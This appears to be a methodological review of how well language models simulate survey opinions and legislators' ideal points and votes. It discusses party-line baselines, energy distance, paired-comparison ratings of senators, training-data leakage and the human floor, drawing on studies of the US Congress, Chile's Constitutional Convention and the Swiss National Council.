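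Measures of distance between whole distributions detect this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) uses one called energy distance. In its usual form, it is twice the average distance between a simulated and a real person, minus the average distance between two simulated people, minus the average distance between two real ones. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the two parties just described, it is 2 × 25 − 17.5 − 20 = 12.5. Bang and colleagues calculate it within each party and on complete sets of survey answers, so it also detects opinions that occur in the wrong combinations. Because it combines every kind of error into one number, it does not show which kind occurred, so the simpler measures are still needed for diagnosis.

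### Vote accuracy and the party-line baseline

Studies that simulate votes usually report accuracy, the percentage of votes the model predicts correctly. The party-line baseline, which is hard to beat in Congress, is the accuracy of predicting that every member votes with the majority of their party.

Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) tracks party unity votes, in which a majority of one party opposes a majority of the other. These votes made up a record 85.3% of roll calls in 2025. On average, House Republicans sided with their party on 95% of them and House Democrats on 93%. In the Senate, the figures were 96% for Republicans and 92% for Democrats. A baseline that predicts every member will vote with their party's majority would, by definition, get the same scores. A model that simulates House members with 94% accuracy on such votes may therefore have no information about them beyond party.

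The baseline's errors are concentrated in a few members. Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat, opposed his party on 35.9% of unity votes, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on 18.9%. Thirty-four House Democrats were eligible for all 254 unity votes and never voted against their party on any of them. No simulation can beat the baseline on those 34, and including them in the average makes models look more alike.

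Suppose ten members of one party each cast 20 votes, and ten of those 200 votes are defections. A simulation that always predicts the party line would be 95% accurate but miss every defection.

| Predictor | Defections predicted | Correct ones among them | Errors | Accuracy | Improvement over party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party line | 0 | 0 | 10 | 95% | 0% |
| Model A | 12 | 6 | 10 | 95% | 0% |
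| Model B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 97% | 40% |
| Model C | 28 | 8 | 22 | 89% | −120% |

The last column uses a formula from Tausanovitch and Warshaw:

improvement over party = (errors of the party line − errors of the model) / errors of the party line

This measure is more informative than accuracy because it shows that Model B's gain of only two points removes 40% of the avoidable errors. But Model A, which finds six of the ten defections, still scores no better than a rule that finds none. Model C scores very poorly on both measures, yet a lobbyist looking for possible rebels might prefer it because it finds eight of the ten defections, though with 20 false alarms. Researchers should therefore report how many real defections a model finds and how many of its predicted defections are real.

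Improving on party is also hard. Tausanovitch and Warshaw tested whether scores from sources such as donations, expert ratings and Twitter followers could predict House votes. The two best scores removed 7.8% and 8.4% of the errors made by predicting votes from party alone, a little over half of what DW-NOMINATE achieved, and some scores made predictions worse. DW-NOMINATE is estimated from the votes, so matching it would be a good result for a model that simulates members without seeing how they voted.

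Defections also shape NOMINATE scores, so checking a simulation against both recorded defections and those scores uses much of the same evidence twice. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) used ideal points that combine several sources and found that conservative Democrats defect more than other Democrats, while conservative Republicans defect less than other Republicans. A faithful simulation should reproduce both this pattern and the overall number of defections.

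The term "party baseline" can also refer to different things. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) reports two for votes in the European Parliament. One predicted that members would vote the way their political group usually votes, and was right 65.28% of the time. The other predicted that they would vote as most of their group did on the particular motion, and was right 88.28% of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, reached 84.20% after reading each member's speech, which is well above the first baseline but below the second.

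Yang and colleagues call the stronger baseline a soft upper bound, since it requires knowing how each group voted. It limits only predictors that ignore individuals, so a model that could identify defectors would exceed it. Scores also depend on the mix of votes. The test set contained equal numbers of votes for and against, but 88% of the votes in the training set were in favour. Always predicting a yes on data with that mix would score 88% without any information about party.

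### Ideological types in Chile's Constitutional Convention

Chumacero (2026), in *Building an Archetype*, encountered the same problem with correlations and tested for it. He asked whether language models could predict, from a proposal's text alone, how an ideological type would vote on it. He used the 4,609 roll calls of the Constitutional Convention that Chileans elected in 2021 to write a new constitution. These votes suit the purpose because they covered issues ranging from property rights to indigenous recognition.

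In June 2026 Chumacero gave five commercial chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) the proposals and short definitions of eight types: communist, socialist, social democrat, liberal, conservative, libertarian, left-wing and right-wing. For each proposal and type, each chatbot answered that the type should approve, should reject, or had no defined vote. The last answer was for procedural motions and texts too vague to judge, such as a reference to a numbered amendment. The prompts contained no members' names, blocs or votes.

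He then compared each type's 'voting record' with those of the Convention's 154 members. The affinity between a member and a type is

affinity = votes on which the two agree / votes on which both have a position

so an affinity of 0.70 with the conservative type means that the member voted as the model thinks a conservative should on 70% of the comparable votes. For a benchmark, Chumacero combined W-NOMINATE and IDEAL estimates of the members' positions, with higher values to the right. If a model understands the types, affinity with the right-wing ones should rise from left to right across the benchmark and affinity with the left-wing ones should fall. He measured this with a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the members.

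Before looking at the models' results, Chumacero tried profiles that ignore the content of the proposals. He took the actual voting record of the most left-wing member and calculated every other member's agreement with it, then did the same for the most right-wing member. These agreement scores had correlations of −0.968 and 0.962 with the benchmark, so one extreme member's votes are enough to recover the left-right order almost perfectly. Chumacero rightly concludes that a high correlation with the benchmark is not a demanding test.

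The models' left-wing types passed it anyway, with correlations between −0.89 and −0.93 (he counts the liberal type, in the American sense, as left-wing). The right-wing types did much worse. The table shows results for the type he defined simply as "right-wing", before and after a filter that keeps only proposals on which the types disagree.

| Model | Substantive proposals | Correlation before filter | Proposals kept | Correlation after filter |
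|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2,457 | 0.82 | 1,874 | 0.87 |
| Claude | 2,469 | 0.51 | 1,260 | 0.88 |
| Copilot | 2,484 | 0.69 | 2,103 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 2,252 | 0.81 | 1,525 | 0.87 |
| Grok | 2,612 | −0.59 | 1,195 | 0.87 |

Before the filter, Grok's result has the wrong sign, because members further to the left tended to agree more with its right-wing type. Chumacero suggests that the models' own political leanings or their reading of the prompt may be responsible. A hypothetical example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose a model expects every type to approve 60 of 100 proposals. A left-wing member approves all 60, and a right-wing member approves only 20. The types disagree on the other 40, where the right-wing type matches the left-wing member on 4 and the right-wing member on 36. Affinity with the right-wing type is then 64% for the left-wing member and 56% for the right-wing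 member. On the 40 disputed proposals alone, it is 10% and 90%.

This problem doesn't affect the left-wing type, because the approvals that all the types share bring it closer to left-wing members, where it should be. This would explain why only the right-wing types failed. It also fits the number of proposals each model lost to the filter. Grok and Claude, which had the weakest results before filtering, lost about half of theirs. Copilot is an exception, since it lost only 15% but was also fairly weak.

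Chumacero's filter keeps a proposal if at least two of the eight types are on each side. Requiring one or three instead made almost no difference. The filter resembles the common practice of dropping lopsided votes before estimating ideal points. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) did this for the US House. But Chumacero drops proposals on which nearly all the simulated types agreed, rather than those on which nearly all the real members did.

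This is partly a strength, because the filter doesn't use the members' votes and so can't simply select the proposals that fit the benchmark. But unlike Chumacero, I think the results before the filter reveal more about whether a model represents the right faithfully. If a model predicts that conservatives will approve a proposal that Chile's conservatives voted against, it has misrepresented them, and the filter hides that error whenever the model predicts that everyone else will approve too.

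The filtered results also don't show that the models can tell neighbouring types apart. Grok's communist, socialist, social democratic and left-wing types all have a correlation of −0.947, and its conservative, libertarian and right-wing types all have a correlation of 0.868. Claude, Copilot and Gemini also have related types whose correlations match to three decimal places. Chumacero counts the similarity of related types as coherence, but flattening would also make a simulated communist and a simulated social democrat vote almost identically.

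His last check tested whether affinity separates members of a political bloc from everyone else, without relying on ideal points. He used the probability that a randomly chosen member has a higher affinity with the matching type than a randomly chosen outsider, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the conservative type and the 21 members of the UDI, a right-wing party, the probability was at least 0.991 for every model. For the communist type and the 11 members of Chile Digno, a mainly Communist coalition, it was between 0.759 and 0.801.

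Chumacero regards this as his strongest evidence, because nobody used the bloc labels to build the types. The UDI result is still easy to achieve, because almost any accurate left-right order would separate a party near the right end. Chile Digno is harder to separate because it had many left-wing neighbours. A cruder profile that human experts coded simply as "not right" reached 0.714 there, and Chumacero takes the difference as a sign that the models' communist type contains finer information about the left. The evidence for this is weak, because with 11 members the confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.51 to 0.86 for the human profile, and 0.60 to 0.92 for the best model).

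### Leakage

Chumacero left names and votes out of his prompts, but the models' training data may have included them. The prompts identified the proposals as part of Chile's 2021–2022 constitutional process, which the press covered extensively, so a model could have drawn on reports of which blocs supported a proposal. This risk remains, but it is smaller than in most studies because nobody has published a list of how a "libertarian constituent" should have voted.

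Published ideal points, roll-call records and survey tables are all on the internet, so a good score on any of them may reflect leakage, meaning recall from the training data. Leakage is a worse problem than reliance on party labels because it inflates scores on the strict measures as well as the lenient ones. In the example with ten defections, a model might follow the party line except on the 40% of votes it has memorised. If those include four of the defections, it makes six errors, giving it the same 97% accuracy and 40% improvement as Model B. On next month's votes, which it could not have memorised, it would follow the party line every time.

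The cleanest remedy is to test on votes or surveys that postdate the model's training data. Researchers can also remove or swap politicians' names to see whether predictions depend on them, or write new material. O'Hagan and Schein invented a family argument over a community garden, in which a parent mutters "these people" and gives one of several reasons. GPT-4's ratings of the parent's politics closely matched their own impressions. This shows that the model can recognise political attitudes in text it has not seen, but it does little to show whether the model's score for a real senator is recalled from its training data.

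### The human floor

The human floor is another reference point for judging a simulation. It is the difference between the results of two samples of real people from the same group, calculated with the same measure the researcher applies to the simulation. Even a perfect simulation would have an error of about this size, so errors are best judged by how far they exceed it.

Bang and colleagues split the respondents to each of three American surveys into two halves. They compared their simulations with people from one half, and treated people from the other half as another simulation. Their main measure, correlation error, compares which opinions go together among simulated people and among real people. For every pair of questions, they squared the difference between the correlation in the simulated group and the correlation in the real group. They then added up the squares and took the square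 root.

On a survey with 14 questions, which form 91 pairs, the floor was 1.10, or a typical difference of 0.12 per pair. Chance would produce about that much difference with some 155 people in each sample. On a survey with five questions, the floor was only 0.26. An error of 1.10 would therefore be the best anyone could expect on the first survey but about four times the floor on the second.

The floor also differs between measures. Depending on the survey, the share of variance explained by party was 1.01 to 1.20 times as large in the second sample of real people as in the first, while within-party standard deviations were 1.00 to 1.04 times as large. Sampling error alone may therefore explain a simulation in which party accounts for 15% too much variance, but a simulation with 15% too little within-party spread almost certainly has a real fault.

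Data on legislators usually involve no sampling, because the record covers the whole chamber. The nearest equivalent to a floor set by sampling error is the uncertainty in the legislators' estimated ideal points.

### Noise that looks like variety

A simulation whose personas are all alike can still match the spread of answers within a party if each answer is partly random, so a matching spread doesn't show that the simulation is faithful. Real supporters of a party differ mostly because they hold different opinions, and they mostly give the same answer if asked again. Bang and colleagues found that when people answered the 14-question survey twice, ten days apart, only 8.1% of answers moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint.

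If simulated supporters have stable positions with a standard deviation of 12, and each answer also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 16, the answers have a standard deviation of 20, because the variances add (144 + 256 = 400). A real party whose members' stable positions had a standard deviation of 20, with no noise in their answers, would produce the same histogram. Asking each respondent the same question twice is the only way to tell them apart. Reliability is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people. In the simulation it is 144/400, or 0.36, which is also the correlation between the two sets of answers. Real people's answers also have a reliability below 1, so Bang and colleagues divide a simulation's reliability by that of human respondents.

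Noise can even improve a score, because simulated opinions on unrelated issues tend to be too strongly correlated and random answers pull correlations towards zero. If two opinions have a correlation of 0.6 among the personas and 0.3 among real people, noise that lowers the reliability of each answer to 0.5 also brings the simulated correlation down to 0.3. The correlation error for that pair is then zero, although the personas are no more realistic. Some popular ways of making simulated voters more varied work largely by adding such noise, so correlation errors can be compared fairly only between simulations with similar reliability.

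Bang and colleagues also built the survey equivalent of a party-line baseline. It uses no language model and draws each answer at random from the real distribution of answers in the respondent's party, so the party means and the spread on each question are correct by design. But its reliability was only 13% of the human level, correlations between unrelated issues were about half as strong as they should be, and the correlation error was 1.97, against the floor of 1.10. Personas simulated with Gemma, a Google model, had an even larger correlation error of 2.64, even after the researchers adjusted their answers to match the same party totals.

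## Asking a model to rate legislators

Ratings are the easiest output to validate, because researchers can compare the model's position for a senator with an ideal point for the same person. Two studies from 2023 tried this with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, which is far weaker than current models. In one, researchers asked the model which of two senators was more liberal, and in the other they asked it for a numerical rating.

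### Comparing senators in pairs

In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Patrick Wu, Jonathan Nagler, Joshua Tucker and Solomon Messing found that GPT-3.5 could not reliably rank the whole Senate. It returned partial lists, changed the order between attempts, or refused. So they asked about two senators at a time, giving only their names, parties and states. The Senate of the 116th Congress (2019–2021) had 102 members, counting replacements, which makes 5,151 pairs. They ran each pair three times.

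The model was asked which of two senators was more liberal, "based on past voting records and statements". For two Republicans, the question had to be which was more conservative, because the model often replied that neither was liberal. A second prompt extracted the name from the model's answer, and a tie counted as half a win for each senator.

They turned the answers into positions with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for scoring competitors from the results of paired contests. Here a senator "beats" another when the language model calls that senator the more conservative of the two. Each senator i has a score λᵢ, and

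log [ P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) ] = λᵢ − λⱼ

Suppose a model compares three invented senators, 20 times for each pair.

| Pair | Result | Odds | Difference in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel against Ivy | 15–5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Kurt against Joel | 15–5 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Kurt against Ivy | 18–2 | 9 | 2.20 |

With Ivy at 0, Joel is at 1.10 and Kurt at 2.20. These scores fit all three results perfectly because adding scores multiplies the odds (3 × 3 = 9). Real answers are less consistent, so an algorithm looks for the scores that make the whole set most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so Wu, Nagler and colleagues used Senator Lisa Murkowski as the reference point, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

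The researchers prefer these scores to a ranked list partly because the gaps between scores have a meaning. But a gap measures how reliably the model separates two senators, not how far apart their policies are. Suppose Kurt beat Joel, Joel beat Ivy and Kurt beat Ivy, each 20 times out of 20. No finite scores would then fit best, since a wider gap would always make the results more probable. To keep scores finite, the researchers apply a correction, which would put Joel exactly halfway between the other two, whether he votes mostly like Ivy or mostly like Kurt. For the same reason, if a model's answers about 102 senators never contradicted each other, the spacing would be the same for any 102 senators. The scores would not show the wide gap between the parties that appears in DW-NOMINATE.

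GPT-3.5's answers were very stable, with a correlation of at least 0.997 between the scores from any two runs. The combined scores correlated much more strongly with DW-NOMINATE across the whole Senate (0.967) than among Democrats (0.838) or Republicans (0.649).

### Recall or inference

The researchers knew that GPT-3.5's training data covered DW-NOMINATE because the model could define it correctly. But a model that had simply memorised the scores should have done better than 0.649 among Republicans, and the disagreements follow a pattern. The table shows the two senators at each end of the scale, including those chosen by political activists whom Daniel Hopkins and Hans Noel had surveyed with similar paired questions.

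| | GPT-3.5 | DW-NOMINATE | Activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most liberal | Sanders, Warren | Warren, Harris | Sanders, Warren |
| Most conservative | Cotton, McConnell | Lee, Paul | Cruz, Cotton |

GPT-3.5 also put Joe Manchin, a Democrat who opposes abortion, to the right of Susan Collins, a Republican who supports abortion rights, whereas DW-NOMINATE has no overlap between the parties. On average, a senator's rank differed by 8.31 places between the two measures, and nine of the ten senators with the largest differences were Republicans. Chuck Grassley moved from 48th most conservative in DW-NOMINATE to 8th in GPT-3.5's ranking, Lindsey Graham from 45th to 11th, and Mitch McConnell from 38th to 2nd. Wu, Nagler and colleagues connect these shifts to the senators' public support for Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees. If they are right, using the word "conservative" in the prompt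 partly measured loyalty to Trump.

A more formal test used partial correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores are related after removing what the other measures predict. Across all senators, GPT-3.5's scores had a partial correlation of 0.62 with the activists' perceptions, 0.44 with DW-NOMINATE and 0.30 with CFscores. In a regression predicting the activists' perceptions, adding DW-NOMINATE to GPT-3.5's scores did not significantly improve the prediction, but adding GPT-3.5's scores to DW-NOMINATE did. This also held within each party. GPT-3.5's scores therefore resemble a senator's reputation among politically engaged people more closely than a voting record.

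This rules out copying from DW-NOMINATE, but not other kinds of recall. Newspapers routinely place Sanders on the far left of the Senate, and a model could repeat that without combining any facts about his record. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because it may produce an explanation to fit the answer it has already given.

Questions without a published answer are a better test. Wu, Nagler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the same senators on support for gun control, where the Senate holds too few votes to estimate positions in the usual way. The new scale correlated only moderately with the left-right one (−0.57 among Democrats and −0.68 among Republicans, negative because conservatives support gun control less). Sanders, who represents a state with many hunters, moved to the middle of his party. Mark Kelly, a centrist on the general scale, became one of the strongest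 supporters of gun control, which he has campaigned for since a gunman shot his wife, the former representative Gabby Giffords. Among Republicans, the new scale explained 21% of the variation in grades from the National Rifle Association, while DW-NOMINATE explained almost none.

Those grades could have been in the model's training data, but the votes on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act could not, because the Senate passed that gun law in June 2022, nine months after the training data ended. Fifteen Republicans voted for it, and the gun-control scores helped predict which ones, even after controlling for DW-NOMINATE. A Republican who scored 0.1 higher had about 8.6 times the odds of voting yes, though the 95% interval is wide (1.7 to 43) because the regression included only 45 senators. GPT-3.5 may still have relied on what was already known about each senator. For example, it rated Pat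 Toomey as the Republican most favourable to gun control, and he had supported background checks for years. The result is therefore good evidence that the model's gun-control scores for senators are useful, but weaker evidence that it inferred anything beyond what was already known.

A third scale, on abortion, put Collins and Murkowski among the Democrats. Within each party, it also predicted the grades that NARAL, an abortion-rights group, gave legislators better than DW-NOMINATE did, but those grades were public before the training data ended.

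Evidence from inside the models suggests that they do not rely on a memorised table of scores. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, prompted three small open models to begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 116th Congress. They recorded the activity of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Using half the politicians, they fitted linear formulas (probes) to predict DW-NOMINATE scores from that activity. For the other half, predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the actual scores.

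That number is less impressive than it seems, because a predictor that knew only party would reach a rank correlation of 0.87 in a chamber with two equal parties. More interestingly, probes fitted only on politicians also ranked news outlets by political slant, with a correlation of 0.80 in one model. News outlets such as Fox News have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so recall of politicians' scores can't explain this result. The models appear to place both people and organisations on a general left-right scale.

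### Asking for a number

O'Hagan and Schein began their study to prove to a colleague that asking a model directly for ideal points was a terrible idea. They gave GPT-3.5 a list of the senators in the 114th Congress (2015–2017) and asked it to score each one, with negative numbers for the left and positive numbers for the right. The model had to score everyone in one reply, so that each number would be relative to the ones before it. Because the order of the list might affect the scores, they shuffled it many times and averaged the results. They also had to add a few sentences to the prompt, saying for instance that the task was subjective and the answers were only for research, because the model often refused without them.

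The prompt did not define "left" and "right." Replacing them with "liberal" and "conservative" made almost no difference. Less familiar scales, such as libertarian to authoritarian, sometimes gave two clusters of scores for the same senator, as if the model were using two meanings of the term. The clusters often merged when the prompt explained the scale.

The averages agreed with DW-NOMINATE about as well as the paired comparisons did (0.97 over all senators, 0.83 and 0.72 within the parties). Over all senators, they also correlated at 0.94 with CFscores and 0.88 with text-based ideal points. Within the parties, the correlations with these two measures were lower than with DW-NOMINATE, and the lowest was with text-based scores among Republicans. Sanders was rated well to the left of every other senator. Manchin and Collins were nearest zero, each on their own party's side, whereas the paired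 comparisons put them in the opposite order. This difference may arise because the studies cover different Congresses, but the question format could also have caused it, which would matter to researchers studying the centre of the Senate.

O'Hagan and Schein then checked the ratings against the senators' tweets. They drew 250 tweets at random for each senator and had GPT-3.5 score each one, including nine already-scored tweets in the prompt to keep the scale consistent. If the ratings by name reflected an understanding of the senators' politics, the average score of a senator's tweets should be close to that senator's rating by name. This was true for Democrats, but for Republicans the result depended heavily on the procedure.

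| Procedure | Correlation with ratings by name, Republicans |
|---|---|
| Score every tweet | 0.29 |
| Score only tweets the model classes as ideological | 0.00 |
| The same, with written reasoning before each answer | 0.47 |

Across both parties, the last procedure gave a correlation of 0.94, which again mostly reflects party. With 54 Republicans in the Senate, even the 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.66. O'Hagan and Schein conclude that ideology is present in Republicans' tweets but subtle, so the model finds it only after some reasoning. GPT-3.5's ratings of Republicans by name may instead have been less accurate to begin with, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The good match among Democrats doesn't prove accuracy either, because one model produced both sets of scores, and a mistake that affected both would make them agree more.

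Numeric scores can also bunch on a few values. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models scored political texts from 1 to 9, for example on how negative a campaign advertisement was. One large Llama model gave either 1 or 8 to most of the advertisements. Different models bunched on different values, so they can't all have the distances between texts right. Paired comparisons did better than plain numbers, and an average weighted by the probability the model assigns to each number did better still. With that average, a text with a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7 scores 6.4 instead of 6. These experiments used texts rather than politicians, but there is no obvious reason the bunching would disappear when a model rates senators by name. Averaging over shuffled lists may reduce it a little.

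### Newer models and other parliaments

The problem of party labels persists in newer models. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction*, Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, a much stronger OpenAI model from 2025, on 225 members of the Swiss National Council who served between 2015 and 2019. They gave the model each member's name, party and bloc, asked for a score from 0 (right) to 10 (left), and told it not to rely only on the party. The benchmark was an item-response model fitted to 1,000 randomly chosen votes.

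| Method | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Party's average vote-based score | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 with three scored examples | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 with examples and parliamentary records | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.11 | 0.86 |
| Apertus-8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |

Giving every member their party's average score beat every language model. The comparison of errors is a little unfair to the models, because the party averages came from the votes themselves while the models had to guess how the benchmark used its scale. But rank correlation does not depend on the scale, and GPT-5 did worse on that measure too. Any information GPT-5 had about individual members did not make up for its mistakes about where the parties stand. Neither column shows whether GPT-5 put members of the same party in the right order.

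GPT-5 placed the Social Democrats too far right, and gave a score of 6.5 to one member whose votes put him at 9.0. The version with parliamentary records placed the Greens too far left, in line with their reputation rather than their votes. Yuan and colleagues explain that the Swiss Greens are reputed to stand to the left of the Social Democrats, but in those years often voted nearer the centre to keep their alliances.

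Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about parties. They had GPT-3.5 compare European parties in pairs, and the resulting scores matched the judgements of experts and ordinary people more closely than they matched the parties' manifestos. They suggest that experts and language models may rely on the same cues and share the same biases.

Ratings from a model would be most useful for politicians who lack other scores. Of the 78 politicians sampled in *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians* (2025), 17 had not sat in parliament in the previous ten years and so had no recent votes to scale, and expert surveys rate only whole parties. A model will rate all 78. But where no other score exists, there is nothing to check the model's rating against, and the politician probably appears rarely in its training data.

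The closest evidence on how quickly a model's information thins out comes from *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), which applied the probing method of Kim and colleagues to 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament. The best rank correlations in three small models were 0.42, 0.46 and 0.67, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the 116th US Congress. Correlations for American politicians from the same years as the European members were between 0.80 and 0.87, so the earlier period was not the main reason for the gap. Nourji thinks English-language training text probably mentions individual European members less often.

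One control in that study gives reason to be cautious about names. The models were asked only to spell an American politician's name backwards, with no mention of politics, yet their internal activity still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores with correlations between 0.68 and 0.77. Some of that is presumably knowledge of the person, but some may be a guess from the gender or ethnicity the name suggests, which a model could make even about someone it had never read about.

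A newly elected member with no earlier public career is the extreme case. If the election came after the training data ended, the model has only the name, party and state in the prompt, so its rating can be little more than a party stereotype adjusted for the state. Wu, Nagler and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested comparing such politicians' campaign materials or tweets instead, so that the model works from text it is given rather than from what it learned about them in training.

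### Federal agencies

Government agencies have no party label, which makes them a useful test of whether paired comparison works without one. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (Wu, 2025) applied the method to 123 US federal agencies. Three open models (Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3 and Phi-4) judged which agency in each of the 7,503 pairs "is perceived to be" more liberal, making each comparison three times. The benchmark was a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives judged agencies' political leanings. The correlations with it were 0.90 for Llama, 0.80 for Mistral and 0.82 for Phi-4.

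These are strong results for a group without party labels, but a model could infer much of the order from the agencies' names, because an agency's job suggests its ideology. The Environmental Protection Agency came out as one of the most liberal, and the immigration enforcement agency ICE and the Department of the Army as two of the most conservative.

Wu wanted the scores to study the mass layoffs that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency began in early 2025. Anyone surveyed after the layoffs would know which agencies had lost staff, which could affect their answers. All three models predated the layoffs. On each model's scores, agencies with a more liberal reputation were more likely to have layoffs, while budget and staff size made no significant difference. An analysis using the 2014 survey had found the same.

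The hypothesis is that officials chose their targets by reputation, so reputation is the right thing to measure here. Wu would accept a model in place of an expert survey only if there is a strong theory that the attribute matters and a survey was once possible but no longer is. Requiring a theory guards against trying prompts until one of the resulting scales happens to fit. That danger is greatest for new scales such as Wu's second, which measures how far people see an agency as producing or spreading knowledge. This scale also predicted the layoffs, but there is no earlier survey to check it against.

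### From a rating to a vote

Good ratings show that a model can order politicians roughly as their public reputations would. In the formula P(yea) = F(b·x − a), that ordering supplies at most x, the politician's position. To vote as a politician does, the model also needs the bill's parameters, a and b, and a way to predict when the politician will depart from the formula.

Even the ideological position a model reports for a legislator may not guide its behaviour in other tasks. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang took the internal directions that predict DW-NOMINATE scores, shifted a model's activations along them, and measured the effect on other political tasks. According to Nourji, the directions transferred to detecting political bias in text but not to simulating voting preferences. If that holds for larger models, a model could place a senator correctly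 but not use that placement when told to vote as that senator.

Model-generated ratings are also a poor standard for judging other model output. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used four language models to judge the neutrality of articles about 1,394 politicians. It took the politicians' positions from expert ratings of their parties and rejected model-generated scores as circular. Given the Swiss results, a study that took GPT-5's ratings as the truth would accept a simulated Social Democrat who was too far to the right as accurate.

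## Simulating the votes of individual legislators

A simulated vote is easy to check against the recorded one, but it is harder to judge how good a given score is. To vote as a particular member, a model has to combine the member's politics with the content of the bill and the wishes of the party. But a rule that uses only the party's wishes already predicts most votes in Congress correctly.

### A simulated House of Representatives

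In *Political Actor Agent*, Li, Gong and Jiang (2025) simulated 432 members of the US House in the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021–2025). They gave each member a profile containing 20 of the member's past votes, the bills the member had sponsored, facts about the district, and personal details such as party, committees and education.

The model then evaluates a bill under three views of a representative's role. A trustee votes for what they judge best, a delegate votes as constituents want, and a follower votes with party leaders. One example is a bill to issue a coin for the Marine Corps' 250th anniversary. A simulated Republican reasoned as a trustee that honouring military service fitted their career, as a delegate that many constituents had served, and as a follower that party leaders backed the bill. The model combined these views into a yes vote.

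The system first simulates the votes of the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the committee behind the bill and members of any caucus with an interest in it. It then adds those votes to the prompts for all other legislators. Because the votes are simulated, the real party line never enters the prompts.

Li and colleagues sorted the votes by date and predicted the later ones. The older systems in the table learn from all the earlier votes, while the simulated members are given only their 20. The figures are accuracy in percent, with yes, no and abstain as the options.

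| System | First 20% of votes for training | First 40% | First 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal-point model using bill texts | 80.9 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| PAR, a network model with expert knowledge | 85.3 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| UPPAM, pre-trained on politicians' language and networks | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 |
| Political Actor Agent with Llama-3-70B | 85.9 | 85.7 | 87.7 |
| Political Actor Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 91.8 | 91.3 | 92.1 |

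The GPT-4o-mini version scores 5.3 points higher than the best competing method when training data is scarce, but only 0.4 points higher when it is plentiful. Its main advantage is therefore that it needs few past votes, which would help with newly elected members. This advantage also depends on the model, since the Llama version scores below UPPAM in every column.

Li and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which matter. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 78.6% without the profile, 80.1% without the three views and 80.7% without the leaders' votes. Within the profile, removing the personal details, the sponsored bills or the voting record each lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points, while removing the facts about the district lowered it by only 0.9. So either the delegate view adds little, or the model can't infer what a district's voters want from its income and population.

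Some of these losses are surprisingly large. Without the voting record, accuracy is only 83.4%, even though a simulated member still has a party label and the simulated vote of the party's leader. Either the simulated leaders often voted the wrong way, or the simulated members did not consistently vote with them. Adding information can also lower accuracy. It fell when Li and colleagues replaced the 20 past votes with every vote in the training period, and it fell further as the record grew longer.

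The model's training data, which for GPT-4o-mini runs to October 2023, may also have included reports of these votes. Li and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage by replacing members' names and bill numbers with random numbers. Accuracy fell to 90.8%. They then swapped the names of members with differing stances, so that each name conflicted with the profile. Accuracy was 90.1%, much higher than it would have been if the model had looked members up by name.

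The model could still have recalled the bill, because a bill's text can identify it without a number. If the model was trained on reports that both parties backed the bill, it can predict most of the votes without any information about the members. The profiles could also reveal how members voted, because they draw on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes were cast.

### How 91.8% compares with the party line

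Neither leakage test removes the party label, and Li and colleagues' main results include no party-line baseline, but published figures are enough to calculate a rough one. The table's first row comes from Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024), and the next two come from a companion Brookings table (2024). The last two rows are calculated from these figures, assuming the parties are equal in size.

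| House of Representatives | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on which the party majorities opposed each other | 63.2% | 53.1% |
| Democrats siding with their party on those votes | 99% | 98% |
| Republicans siding with their party on those votes | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy of the party-line baseline on those votes | 97.5% | 96% |
| Accuracy it would need on all other votes to reach 91.8% overall | 82% | 87% |

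The baseline is therefore well above 91.8% on votes that divide the parties, but on other votes it could be above or below that figure. If 400 of 430 members support a bill, predicting that every member votes with the majority is correct for 93% of them. If every Democrat and 60% of an equally large Republican party support it, the same prediction is correct for 80%.

The baseline could be lower if Li and colleagues counted absent members as abstaining, because it would miss every absence. Roll Call's *End of proxy option drives increase in missed House votes* (2024) puts participation at 97.8% in 2021 and 2022, so the baseline would need 88% and 91% on the other votes instead of 82% and 87%. Party divisions could also lower it, since the later votes include 2023, when House Republicans were openly divided. According to Roll Call's *House GOP had lowest win rate on party unity votes since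 1982* (2024), many of the party-unity votes they lost that year were on amendments to spending bills, and a majority party that loses such votes usually has defectors.

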